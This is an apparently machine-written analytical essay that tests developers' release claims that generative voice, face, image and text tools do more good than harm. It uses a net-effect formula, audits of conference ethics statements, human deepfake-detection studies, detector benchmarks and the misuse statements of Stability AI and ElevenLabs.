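# Developers' claims that generative tools do more good than harm, and how they have held up

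## What developers claim at release and how a claim can be tested

Generative tools are programs trained on large collections of existing speech, images, video or text to produce similar new material from examples or instructions. The same program can read a newspaper aloud to a blind person or imitate a stranger's voice on the telephone, so companies and researchers who release such a tool often state publicly that it will do more good than harm. This statement, called a release claim, is a prediction about what people will do with the tool and how that will affect others, although it usually comes without figures and sounds like opinion. Anyone can test it by comparing its premises with later events.

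### Four kinds of tool

A voice-cloning tool takes a written text and a recording of a particular person, and returns speech that sounds like that person reading the text. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024), a classification of the harms that speech generators cause, distinguishes the prompt that supplies the words from the prompt that supplies the voice. Ordinary text-to-speech needs only the words and reads them in a stock voice. *BanglaBox* (Ahmed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Bangladeshi Bangla that clones a voice from only three to ten seconds of speech. Twenty-four native speakers rated its naturalness at 4.56 out of 5, compared with 4.76 for human recordings.

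A face-swapping tool uses a picture of one person to put their face into a picture or video of someone else. Related tools animate a portrait so that it talks, and some handle both face and voice. The method in *ID-LoRA* (2026) preserves both from one short reference clip. When the result shows a real person doing or saying something they did not, it is a deepfake.

An image generator takes a written description, and in many versions a further guide such as a sketch or a body pose, and returns a matching picture. *FlashControl* (2026) presents a generator that makes a user-controlled picture in a single step, and lists cheaper misleading images among the drawbacks.

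A language model, or text generator, takes an instruction or an opening passage and writes the text that follows. Because code and commands are text too, developers also use language models as agents that operate other software. This adds computer intrusion to the possible harms, which already included fake news.

### Four ways of releasing one

Some developers publish a paper but not the model. Barnett (2023), in *The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models*, found two teams that did this because they feared misuse. One had built a text-to-music generator, and the other had built a voice cloner that it thought people would probably use for impersonation.

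Hosted access lets outsiders use a model through the developer's servers, where the developer can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts. The developer can also leave out a capability. Google and Microsoft sell Bangla speech services, but Ahmed and colleagues could not compare the services' voice cloning with their own because customers cannot add a speaker's voice.

In a staged release, the developer makes a tool available in steps, to more people or in stronger versions, and watches for misuse between steps. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2, starting with the smallest version.

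A developer that releases a model with open weights publishes the trained model itself. Anyone can then run it and change it, and the developer cannot recall it. *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a voice-cloning model released this way. The report names fraud and disinformation as possible results, but leaves safeguards to whoever builds a product on the model, urging them to consider watermarks and checks on the speaker's consent.

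Many releases fall in between. *SEAM* (2026), a method for extending speech tools to languages with little recorded data, publishes part of its code but withholds the full model weights to limit unauthorised cloning. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) describes a research collection that includes cloned voices, and shares that audio only with people who give their identity, institution and purpose and sign an agreement. It also concedes, as many releases do not, that a licence to use someone's recordings is not consent to make that person's voice say new sentences, and that the authors had not obtained such consent.

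### The claim as developers write it

Ahmed and colleagues end their paper with a typical release claim. Over 230 million people speak Bangla, but it has few good speech tools. The researchers expect theirs to help with screen readers for visually impaired people, audiobooks and spoken news, and believe these benefits "substantially outweigh misuse risks when the system is used responsibly". They published the recordings, weights and code with the paper, without conditions.

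The claim covers only what happens "when the system is used responsibly," which makes it close to true whatever happens, because misuse is irresponsible by definition. The benefits and risks also come from different features. Screen readers and audiobooks need a good Bangla voice, but the danger comes from the ability to copy a stranger's voice from a ten-second clip, which those uses don't require. Google and Microsoft already supply Bangla voices without that ability. There may be good reasons to want both in one system (a person losing their speech to illness might want to keep their own voice), but the ethics statement doesn't give any.

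The statement lists three safeguards. Every clip carries an inaudible watermark so that outsiders can detect the system's output. The other two, written consent and research-only terms, protect the people who recorded the training data in the studio, but not the person whose voice a user later copies. The research-only terms are also hard to reconcile with the licence on the published recordings, CC BY 4.0, which permits commercial use.

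A narrower claim is easier to test. *Rescind* (2026), a paper on detecting manipulated images in biomedical papers, identifies one risk, that forgers might study its test set to learn where detectors are weak, and concludes that the benefit to defensive research outweighs it. Only verified researchers can get the forgery-making tools. Evidence that forgers had used the test set to beat detectors would count against the claim.

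### What the claim amounts to

"More good than harm" compares two worlds, one in which the developer releases the tool and one in which the developer does not. Writing B for benefit and H for harm, with 1 for the world with the release and 0 for the world without it:

$$\text{Net effect} = (B_1 - B_0) - (H_1 - H_0)$$

The release claim is the claim that this number is above zero. Researchers call the difference H₁ − H₀ the marginal risk of the release. Both harms cover every tool of the kind, whoever made it, since a fraudster who cannot get the new voice cloner may simply use an older one. In each world the harm from misuse breaks down into four factors:

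$$H = \text{uses} \times \text{misuse share} \times \text{fraction let through} \times \text{average harm per misuse}$$

The misuse share is the fraction of all uses intended as misuse, and the fraction let through is the part of those attempts that safeguards such as filters and identity checks fail to stop. Multiplying the first three factors gives the number of successful misuses, and the last factor is their severity. This fits the usual definition of risk, which Hutiri and colleagues give as the likelihood and severity of harm on exposure to a hazard.

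Some invented numbers show how the pieces behave. Suppose people use voice cloners ten million times a year if the new tool comes out and eight million times if it does not. In both worlds one use in a thousand is a misuse, safeguards let half of those through, and each success does 500 dollars of damage. The harm is then 2.5 million dollars with the release and 2 million without it, so the release adds half a million. If each use is worth one dollar to the user, the release adds 2 million dollars of benefit and the net effect is plus 1.5 million. Now raise the average harm per misuse to 5,000 dollars and leave everything else alone. The release adds 5 million dollars of harm against the same 2 million of benefit, and the net effect is minus 3 million. One number, which nobody in the example had measured, decides the sign. (Dollars keep the arithmetic simple; whether anyone can price a harm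 such as sexual humiliation is a separate dispute.)

Because the factors multiply, a reassuring figure for one of them doesn't show that total harm is low. If a developer cuts the misuse share tenfold while the number of uses grows tenfold, the number of misuses stays the same. An estimate of average harm per misuse also has to include everyone affected. Hutiri and colleagues studied 35 incidents from 2019 to 2023 and found that one misuse often harms several groups of people at once. In the American "swatting" cases, callers used synthetic voices to report bogus bomb threats, and police then closed schools or forced their way into homes. The calls harmed residents who had never used a speech generator, deceived the officers, and left the public to pay for the response. A few very bad cases can dominate the average.

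The formula leaves out harm that arises without misuse, such as a music generator putting session musicians out of work. The author checklist for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS also covers harms that occur when a technology works as intended. *FaithfulFaces* (2026), a paper on keeping a person's face consistent in generated video, reproduces the checklist. Where such harm is large, it needs its own term in H, and a release claim that mentions only misuse leaves it out.

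### The five premises

Developers seldom defend the whole claim that their tools do more good than harm. They make supporting statements, nearly all of which fall under five premises, and each premise concerns a different part of the formula for net effect.

| Premise | Part of the formula it acts on | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Release puts people on their guard | Lowers average harm per misuse | People who know of the tool are harder to deceive |
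| Misuse will be rare | Lowers the misuse share | Few users want to do harm, or doing it takes too much effort |
| Safeguards will contain misuse | Lowers the fraction let through | Filters, checks and licence terms stop people who mean to misuse the tool |
| Someone else would have released it anyway | Raises harm without release | An equally usable tool would have reached the same people at about the same time |
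| The benefits will be large | Raises benefit with release | People take the tool up for purposes they could not otherwise serve as well |

Papers on generating faces often argue that release helps people recognise the risks or detect forgeries. *3DiFACE* (2025), which animates three-dimensional faces in the style of a given speaker, justifies sharing its code partly as a way to expose the risks and help researchers train software to spot forgeries. *Avatar Forcing* (2026), on talking avatars that react in real time, invites others to train deepfake detectors on its output. But better tools can also make fakes harder to spot, as some developers admit. *Adaptive Identity Anchoring* (2026) proposes better training data for video face swapping, and its ethics statement concedes that the method would remove one of the signs viewers use to recognise a synthetic face.

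Arguments that misuse will be rare tend to rest on the effort it takes. *FreeTalk* (2026) describes a tool that animates a three-dimensional scan of a head. The paper says that an abuser would need such a scan of the victim, which is much harder to get than a video, but that some risk remains. It also promises that the licence on the published weights will forbid animating real people without their consent. Such a licence reduces the fraction of misuse let through only so far as abusers obey it or someone enforces it.

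It helps to separate safeguards a developer has built from those it only recommends. The Bangla system has a watermark, while *ID-LoRA* advocates for watermarks and consent checks. A recommendation changes nothing in the formula until somebody follows it.

The same paper makes the argument from inevitability. It states that its method adds no fundamentally new risks to those of Kling, ElevenLabs and HeyGen, commercial services that already offer similar capabilities. *Loki* (2026), on animating portraits, makes the same comparison with existing portrait-animation systems. The comparison is sound only if the existing tools match the new one on every factor in the formula. Commercial hosts can refuse a request or close an account, but *ID-LoRA* describes itself as an open research framework, and the fraction let through may be quite different for a tool that people run themselves.

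Developers usually present benefits as a list of uses. For *Loki*, these are dubbing, virtual avatars, and communication for people with facial paralysis or speech impairments. These are real benefits, but a list doesn't show how many people would gain or what they use now. Developers who rely fully on the inevitability argument also can't count the benefits in full. If someone else would have released an equivalent tool next month, the benefits would soon have arrived without this release too, so B₀ rises along with H₀. In the invented example, ten million uses in both worlds would make the net effect exactly zero.

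### How often researchers weigh harm against benefit

Research papers are the best record of what developers say at release, because conferences began to ask for statements of impact. In 2020 NeurIPS required every submission to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. Reviewers could flag a paper on ethical grounds, but they could not reject it over the impact statement alone. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), 13 papers went to ethics advisers, and the conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition of changes.

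Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected all 1,898 statements from that year. About 10 per cent of the papers opted out, most often in theoretical fields, where a quarter did. The average statement was 169 words long, and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, was 4,337. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. The researchers call these counts a crude proxy. They would miss a sentence about helping hospitals, for example, because it contains no synonym of "positive".

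*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) sorts the content of 300 of the same statements into themes. Some authors named only benefits. Others wrote that no one would be disadvantaged by their research. One team argued that its contribution was unlikely to help abusers because the technology was "already available to anyone", so the argument from inevitability was in print by 2020. Only 18 of the 300 discussed effects on the media, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

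NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after a year and put a question about negative impacts into a checklist. Barnett studied research on generative audio, which is much closer to the subject of release claims. She searched a computing library and a preprint server for work from February 2018 to February 2023, screened 884 records, and read the 171 papers that fitted. Of these, 112 (65 per cent) mentioned a positive effect on society and 16 (9 per cent) mentioned a negative one, mostly in one to three sentences. Among 32 papers on text-to-speech, two mentioned harm. One person did all the coding, which is a weakness, but changing how a few doubtful cases were coded would not close the gap.

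Those figures date from before voice cloning became an ordinary consumer product. Later audits found more ethics statements but not much more weighing of benefits against harms. In *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) looked at the 2024 meeting of ISMIR, the main conference on music information retrieval, which offers authors an extra page for ethics. Of 133 papers, 37 used the page and 29 (22 per cent) discussed possible harms. That is higher than the earlier 9 per cent, but the samples differ too much for a proper comparison. The researchers also read 25 prominent papers on music generation, most of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen had an ethics statement. Two of those statements mentioned imitating a voice, and the researchers thought many were meant to head off criticism.

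For *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) extracted the responsible-research checklists from 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, a leading conference on language technology. They report that 53 per cent of authors in the main track dismissed the potential risks of their work, based on answers to a question about whether the paper discusses any. Among authors who answered "no", 17.1 per cent left the compulsory explanation blank. A "no" is not always a fault, since many papers at such a conference release nothing that a criminal would want. Some authors who answered "yes" pointed to a section on limitations that dealt only with technical matters.

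The closest count of how often researchers weigh harms against benefits covers a risky kind of tool, language-model agents that test computer systems by attacking them. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, later updated with work from 2026) audited 54 papers on these agents. Fifty-seven per cent of the papers recognised that others could misuse the agent, and 15 per cent reported a concrete measure against misuse, but 91 per cent described how the researchers had protected their own experiment. All 54 named somebody who would benefit, but only four explicitly weighed harms against benefits and stated a decision about whether to go ahead.

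Conference rules help to explain why impact statements are thin. The paper template of ICML, another large machine-learning conference, includes a sentence that authors may copy as their whole statement: the work may have many consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". *Tool-Genesis* (2026) contains the template's instructions in place of an impact statement.

Fully argued release claims are therefore rare. Critics usually have to piece a claim together from a safeguard in one paragraph and a list of benefits in another, and only its premises are specific enough to check. The evidence does not cover what companies say at product launches, and researchers may have considered harm without mentioning it in a paper.

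### Four verdicts

Testing a premise means finding the part of the formula it concerns, looking for measurements made after release, and comparing them with the developer's prediction. There are four possible verdicts.

A premise held if measurements show the effect the developer predicted, and the effect is roughly large enough to support the argument. It partly held if the effect was real but smaller than that, or appeared only for some tools, groups of people or periods. It failed if measurements show no such effect, or the opposite one. It cannot be judged if nobody measured the effect, if there is no comparison for what would have happened without the release, or if its wording is too vague for any result to contradict it.

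Two mistakes can undermine the last verdict. The first is to take an absence of reported abuse as evidence that misuse was rare, when abuse can only be reported if someone is in a position to see it. The operator of a hosted service can count refused requests and closed accounts. The publisher of open weights can't see how people use the model after downloading it, so an absence of reports is to be expected whether misuse is rare or common. The second mistake is to treat a handful of shocking cases as proof that a premise failed. Such cases prove that misuse happens, which hardly any developer denies, but they don't show what share of all uses it makes up.

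A verdict on a claim should also be dated, since the tools and the public's wariness of them both change. As of December 2026, two months after its publication, the claim about the Bangla voice cloner cannot be judged. Its makers cannot count uses because the weights are public, and almost any count would be compatible with the claim because it is conditional on responsible use.

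## The claim that release puts people on their guard

Most of the premises behind release claims make a tool's danger look small. People who hold the awareness premise instead accept that others will use the tool to deceive, and they argue that release is the remedy. Once everybody knows that a program can copy a voice, they reason, nobody will trust a voice blindly, and deceivers will lose the advantage of surprise.

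Lyrebird, a company that three University of Montreal doctoral students launched in April 2017, made an unqualified version of this argument. Its software could copy a voice from one minute of speech, and the founders advertised it with invented remarks in the voices of Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton. *Lyrebird AI Learns to Copy Voices in 1 Minute* (Crowe, 2017) reprinted their ethics page, where they warned that the technology could mislead diplomats and help people commit fraud or steal an identity. They still favored making it available to anyone, and wrote that by doing so "we want to ensure that there will be no such risks".

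Alexandre de Brébisson, a founder of Lyrebird, made the full argument for release in an interview with Lomas (2017), in *Lyrebird is a voice mimic for the fake news era*. He thought "the positive aspects overcome the bad ones", and compared the tool to a hammer and to Photoshop, which had taught people that photographs can be faked.

The developers of DeepFaceLab, a free face-swapping program, made a similar case and added a second argument. In *DeepFaceLab*, Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020) argue that catching a fake after it has spread is always too late, so it matters more that ordinary internet users know what a deepfake is and how people make one. They quote the saying "The best defense is a good offense". They also argue that researchers need high-quality forgeries to train detectors, and that DeepFaceLab supplies them.

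By October 2026, researchers had published a face swapper and justified it with the second argument alone. *Adversarial Latent Diffusion Distillation for One-Step Identity Swapping* (Shchekotov, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) presents ALADDIN, which swaps a face in about 0.3 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for the strongest comparable method. The researchers concede that this speed makes it easier to produce deceptive and non-consensual images in bulk. They write that their interest comes from identity checks, and that people who defend those checks need training examples as good as the attackers' fakes. They don't mention raising public awareness.

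The awareness argument has four steps:

1. The developer releases the tool.
2. People who did not know that such tools exist find out.
3. They remember it, and doubt, at the moment when someone uses a fake on them.
4. Their doubt changes what they do, so the fake does less damage.

All four have to hold, and the gain at the end has to be large enough. In the previous section's invented example, release raised the number of uses from eight million to ten million a year, and misuses rose in proportion. Awareness would have to cut the average harm per misuse by a fifth just to return total harm to its original level, and would have to eliminate that harm entirely for Lyrebird's claim of "no such risks" to be true.

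### Awareness without release

Lyrebird's website had 100,000 visits on its first day, according to Lomas, and visitors played the samples a million times. Nobody outside the company could use the software yet, and the publicity came from a handful of recordings. A developer who mainly wants to warn the public can therefore publish samples without releasing the tool. Only the awareness that release adds beyond this counts in its favour.

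The founders themselves seem to have moved towards this view. When they opened a public test version in January 2018, users had to create a voice by reading about thirty sentences from the screen, so they could not use a recording of somebody else. In The Next Web's *I trained an AI to copy my voice* (2018), the company said it was now introducing the technology "incrementally so that society can adapt to it". But it also said it could produce anyone's voice with their permission, and did not explain how it would check that permission.

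In 2019 Lyrebird merged with Descript, which makes software for editing podcasts, and its technology became a feature for correcting a recording by typing the missing words. Descript limited the feature to the user's own voice by having users read randomly generated sentences aloud, a method it credited to the Lyrebird team. The trade publication Voicebot reported in *Descript Acquires Lyrebird and Lands $15 Million in Funding* that Lyrebird's public demonstration had disappeared and its old web address led to Descript's site. Descript's current ethics statement still requires the spoken consent of the voice's owner. The company says it is "unclear" how people can detect deepfakes.

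The developers who argued that giving everyone voice cloning would make it safe never let the general public copy a stranger's voice. That is to their credit, but nobody can test their prediction on their own product. Other companies' products do allow a test. By 2024, for example, ElevenLabs was selling instant voice cloning for as little as five dollars a month.

### Telling a fake by ear or by eye

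In most laboratory studies of deepfakes, researchers tell participants that some of the items are fake, often play them labelled examples, and then ask them only to judge the items. Participants therefore already have the knowledge and alertness that release is supposed to produce. If awareness helps people spot fakes, it should help in these studies.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned 220 American voices with ElevenLabs. Of the 604 listeners they recruited, 300 heard clips one at a time and judged whether each was real or artificial. They correctly identified 60.8 per cent of the clones and 67.4 per cent of the real voices, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The clips averaged about five seconds, and longer ones were somewhat easier to judge.

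The remaining 304 listeners heard two clips in a row and judged whether the same person was speaking. Barrington and colleagues told them nothing about artificial voices, which makes their task closer to ordinary life. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener judged them to be the same person in 83 per cent of trials. The typical listener confused two different people with similar voices in 11 per cent of trials, so listeners were not just answering "same" every time.

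A larger study, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, November 2026), gives a lower figure. It collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person 59 per cent of the time, but they judged two real recordings of one person to be the same only 69 per cent of the time. A voice that sounds slightly wrong is therefore weak evidence of a fake, because genuine recordings of one person sound wrong to strangers nearly as often.

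Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, asked 172 adults aged 18 to 30 to judge whether faces and voices were real or AI-generated. They classified 65 per cent of the faces and 54 per cent of the voices correctly. In both tasks they tended to answer "real", although they knew that some were fake. Their confidence in a judgement about a voice did not predict whether it was right.

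Human listeners appear to do a little better at detecting fake voices in older studies. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 of these studies in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* and found that many report accuracies between 60 and 80 per cent. However, six of the 12 used forgery collections from 2017 to 2021, and the choice of cloning system can shift average accuracy by up to 20 points. Knowing the speaker may not help much. In one of the studies, listeners who knew a professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice as fake only 37 per cent of the time.

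People may need instruction as well as awareness. The best-known test of that idea, *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces* (Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg, 2022), used faces from a generator that is now old. It divided 280 people into a control group and three groups that each got a different kind of help with spotting fakes. Overall accuracy was 62 per cent, and none of the three kinds of help raised it significantly. Participants were highly confident both when they were right and when they were wrong. Some later studies of voices found that training or feedback helps, but Ivory and colleagues describe the gain from feedback as marginal.

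Awareness, then, buys a few points above guessing for cloned voices and somewhat more for faces, under conditions that favour the person judging.

### The urgent telephone call

The listening experiments don't refute the version of the argument that Lyrebird's founders made. The founders wanted people to stop treating recordings as proof, as many people did with photographs after Photoshop. They never promised that people would hear the difference, and someone who distrusts every recording on principle doesn't need to hear what is wrong with a particular one.

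De Brébisson himself gave a reason to doubt this claim when he conceded to The Verge that people who know about Photoshop still fall for convincing fake photographs in the right context. In Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice*, Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said experts would probably still be able to find out when someone had tampered with audio, "but I'm not saying that everybody will check."

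A phone call is about the worst setting for checking whether a voice is real. Within days of Lyrebird's launch, the security writer Bruce Schneier named fake phone calls as the larger danger in *Forging Voice* (2017), asking readers to imagine an attacker who can sound, live, like someone the victim knows. The Next Web's *Eerie tech promises to copy anyone's voice* (2017) foresaw people giving sensitive information to a supposed partner or relative, and employees obeying a supposed boss. Such a call carries no label and can't be replayed. The caller gives a reason to act at once, and checking means treating what sounds like a frightened daughter as a possible criminal. For earlier publicity to help, the victim has to remember during the call something they read in the news a year ago.

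According to truth-default theory in psychology, people assume that a message is genuine until something makes them suspicious. Ivory and colleagues think laboratory studies may therefore overestimate how well people spot fakes, because the instructions make participants more suspicious than they would be in daily life.

Suspicion does not always protect people. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on telephone scams in which people often stayed on the line and complied even though they voiced suspicion. Release could therefore make people aware of the technology and suspicious of a call without stopping them from complying. The paper's own experiment used the opening seconds of scam calls, half of them read by people and half by artificial voices. Participants judged 37.5 per cent of the voices correctly. With only 22 participants, two human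 speakers and two stock artificial voices, the experiment was too small for that figure to mean much, but it provides no evidence that a suspicious script makes a voice easier to judge.

In one study that points the other way, Gohsen and colleagues had 30 people judge cloned newsreaders' voices while doing a simple memory exercise, and the exercise did not generally make their judgments worse. Their judgments improved when the researchers showed related news footage alongside the audio. Distraction alone may matter less than one would expect, though a memory exercise is a mild strain compared with a call about a child in custody.

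A rule that requires no judgement of the voice ought to help, such as having people hang up and ring the caller back on a number they already have. A bank or a police force can teach that rule even if voice cloners are not available for anyone to download.

Lyrebird's literal prediction, that there would be no such risks, was wrong. In January 2024, nearly seven years after the ethics page, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call in which President Biden's cloned voice told them not to vote in the primary. Barrington and colleagues report that the man who made the recording was paid 150 dollars. The weaker prediction, that wide awareness makes each fake less damaging, cannot be judged even with a full count of fraud losses, because there is no unwarned public to compare with.

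### Real recordings that people dismiss as fake

Awareness of voice cloning also makes people doubt genuine recordings. Someone recorded taking a bribe can claim that the recording is synthetic, and the excuse becomes more plausible as voice cloning becomes better known. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. Lyrebird's founders foresaw it and wanted to draw attention to how little a recording might prove in future. But courts, journalists and victims of abuse rely on recordings, and a public that discounts all of them loses useful evidence.

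The experiments give an idea of the size of the problem. The listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues called 32.6 per cent of the real voices artificial. Suppose that one recording in a hundred is a clone and that people judge as those listeners did. Out of 10,000 recordings they would reject about 61 of the 100 clones and about 3,230 of the 9,900 real ones. Fewer than two in every hundred recordings that they rejected would be fake. (People outside a laboratory are less suspicious, so they would reject fewer recordings of both kinds.)

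Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse such judgements, separates two things that "being on guard" runs together. One is sensitivity, written d′, which measures how well a person can tell real from fake; zero means not at all. The other is the threshold, the amount of oddness a person tolerates before calling something fake. A warning can lower the threshold without improving sensitivity. In the standard model the two kinds of rejection are tied together:

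$$\text{real items rejected} = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\text{fakes rejected}) - d'\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of cases below a given point on the bell curve. Ivory and colleagues measured an average d′ of 0.20 for voices and 0.85 for faces. Putting those values into the formula shows how much more often a typical participant would mistake real voices and faces for fakes if they were more suspicious.

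| Share of fakes rejected | Real voices rejected | Real faces rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 20% |
| 80% | 74% | 50% |
| 95% | 93% | 79% |

Wariness is a poor defence against cloned voices, because a listener suspicious enough to catch four in five clones must also disbelieve about three in four real voices.

Some evidence suggests that exposure to good fakes makes people more inclined to call things fake but little better at telling real from fake. Ivory and colleagues mention a training study on faces in which participants became more sceptical without becoming more accurate. They also describe an experiment by Nadine Lavan and colleagues in which listeners judged the same real voices to be less real when they heard them next to good clones than next to cruder synthetic speech. Nobody in these studies counted how often people have escaped blame by calling a true recording fake,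 so the size of this "liar's dividend" outside the laboratory remains a guess.

### Forgeries as training data for detectors

The strongest part of the case for release is that it helps detection research, because detectors are trained on examples of forgeries. Forgeries made with Petrov and colleagues' methods, for example, went into the dataset of the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a million-dollar contest that Facebook and Microsoft launched. Later collections are broader. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes one, DF40, that covers 40 ways of generating fakes, including face swapping. Researchers could hardly have assembled it without access to other people's generators or their output.

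*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested the resulting detectors on material that circulated in 2024 and found that they did much worse than on the laboratory fakes for which their makers had reported excellent scores. It measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best open-source detector run without retraining reached 0.58. Compared with the academic datasets, average AUC fell by 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images. The researchers suspect that the detectors had learned quirks of the academic datasets that do not occur in current fakes.

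Retraining on the newer material helps, but not enough. The image part of the collection contains 1,191 fakes and 759 real pictures, according to *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025), and three retrained open-source models classified between 61 and 69 per cent correctly. A program that answered "fake" every time would score 61 per cent on the whole set. The best commercial detector reached 82 per cent. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* adds that no commercial system reached 90 per cent on any part of the collection, though its researchers are presenting their own detector and so have a reason to stress the weakness of others. Barrington and colleagues note that even a good detector usually examines a file after the event and cannot yet interrupt a call.

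These failures show that years of openly available forgeries have not produced dependable detectors. They also support Shchekotov and colleagues, because if detectors fail for lack of up-to-date examples, researchers need better forgeries than they have had. But a developer can give researchers forged videos, which is what the Deepfake Detection Challenge required, without giving everyone the program that makes them.

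DeepFaceLab's developers made its code public in 2018 and kept improving it. By 2020 they described it as almost as easy to use as a point-and-shoot camera, and they counted more than 100 million views of videos made with it. Their paper mentions no check on whose face a user swaps. Its broader-impact section covers entertainment, savings for film studios and the motivation the tool gives detection researchers, but leaves out the harassment and misinformation that the developers had acknowledged in the introduction. In what they published, they did not separate the benefit to detection from the harm of giving everyone access.

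Shchekotov and colleagues openly released a classifier that recognises ALADDIN's images, but they offer the model's weights only to researchers who apply and accept terms against impersonation, fraud and non-consensual content. They acknowledge that the classifier is not a general deepfake detector, so it will not help against the many other face swappers in circulation. The code is also public, and the first of the two training stages took about four and a half hours on four data-centre chips, so withholding the weights mainly stops people who lack the hardware or skill to train the model again.

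## The claim that misuse will be a small share of use

The awareness argument is that the damage can be reduced even though many people will misuse a tool. A more common argument is that few people will misuse it. This is a claim about the misuse share in the formula for harm, but developers seldom give a number for it. They say that most people are decent, or that nearly everything they have seen so far is harmless. Either statement can be true even as the number of victims rises.

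### Stable Diffusion and ElevenLabs

Stability AI, a London company, released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, to researchers first and then to everyone, with open weights. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, objected to OpenAI charging for access to its rival model DALL-E, blocking certain words and shutting out whole countries. He argued that users were responsible for behaving ethically and legally, and that putting the model in public hands would do more good than harm. When the news site TechCrunch asked him about pornography and deepfakes, he answered that "a percentage of people are simply unpleasant and weird, but that's humanity" (Smith, 2023, *OpenAI’s actions 'fundamentally wrong', says Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque*).

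The claim gives no figure for the share of misuse, so no count of abusive images could contradict it. It also attributes that share to human nature, which a developer can do little about. Stability AI hoped for enormous use. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* describes a model "empowering billions of people" to make art, and if one per cent of one billion people misused it, that would be ten million people.

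Mostaque offered some evidence in Weights & Biases' *Emad Mostaque*, a podcast interview from November 2022. According to him, users of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for offensive humour, had had Stable Diffusion for ten weeks and had made little except images of grotesque bodies that gave them nightmares. He also said that a developer can decide on a release by estimating the good and the bad and comparing them, or by minimising the worst thing it might regret, an approach he attributed to companies that hold their models back. His own case depends on the first method, which needs estimates, but the only evidence he gave was those ten weeks on one forum.

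In the same interview he said that some staff did not want to support a model that could make sexual images, and that the company had decided to release no more such models. Version 2, which came out that month, made such pictures harder to produce, evidently because of a very small share of users. Fortune (2022) reports that he explained the change to users by saying the company could allow either images of children or pornography, but that allowing both was asking for disaster.

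The second claim came from ElevenLabs, which opened a test version of its voice cloner on 23 January 2023. According to Futurism's *Series of Un4Chanate Events*, the company was "already being forced to reckon with" misuse a little over a week later. Fortune (2023) reported that people had circulated fake audio of Hillary Clinton reading a transphobic text, of Bill Gates saying that the COVID-19 vaccine causes AIDS, and of the actress Emma Watson reading *Mein Kampf*. ElevenLabs replied on Twitter that it saw its technology "overwhelmingly applied to positive use" but also "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases", according to the AI Incident Database (2023), a public archive of harms involving AI.

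Both halves of ElevenLabs's statement can be true. If use of a new service triples in a week and the share of misuse stays the same, misuse also triples. But the company also wrote that it could trace any clip back to the user who made it, so it could have counted the misuse. It described the share in words rather than giving a number, and SpaceDaily reported that it gave no details of the cases.

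A year later, Mati Staniszewski, the chief executive of ElevenLabs, said in an interview that 99 per cent of the "use cases" the company saw were positive, and that five of its 40 employees handled content moderation (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024, *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs*). The company also announced that its platform had generated more than 100 years of audio in twelve months. If the other one per cent were a share of that audio, it would come to about a year of sound, or about a million half-minute clips. But "use cases" could mean kinds of use, customers or clips, and each would give a different total.

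A host can also only count the misuse it recognises, so "99 per cent of what we are seeing" is an upper limit on the share of legitimate use. ElevenLabs suspended the account behind the fake Biden call to New Hampshire voters only after Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, had traced the audio to ElevenLabs' software. When reporters first ran the telephone recording through ElevenLabs' detector, it gave a 2 per cent likelihood that the clip was synthetic or came from the company. After Pindrop cleaned up the recording, the detector gave 84 per cent.

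### When a small share is a large number

Suppose people make 10 million images a day with a generator and 0.1 per cent of them, or 10,000, are abusive. If use then grows tenfold and the misuse share falls to 0.02 per cent, the developer can truthfully report that the share has fallen by four-fifths, even though the number of abusive images has doubled to 20,000 a day.

Figures that OpenAI published in October 2025 show that a small share of users can be a large number of people, though they concern distress rather than misuse. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It had put its weekly users at 800 million earlier that month, so the shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. This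 doesn't mean that the chatbot caused their distress, since any service with 800 million users will have many unwell people among them.

The share also depends on the unit counted. OpenAI estimated that 0.05 per cent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, a third of the corresponding share of users, although the definition for messages was somewhat broader. The share of messages is lower because people in a crisis also talk to the chatbot about other things. A developer who wants a reassuring figure can usually get one by dividing by the largest total available.

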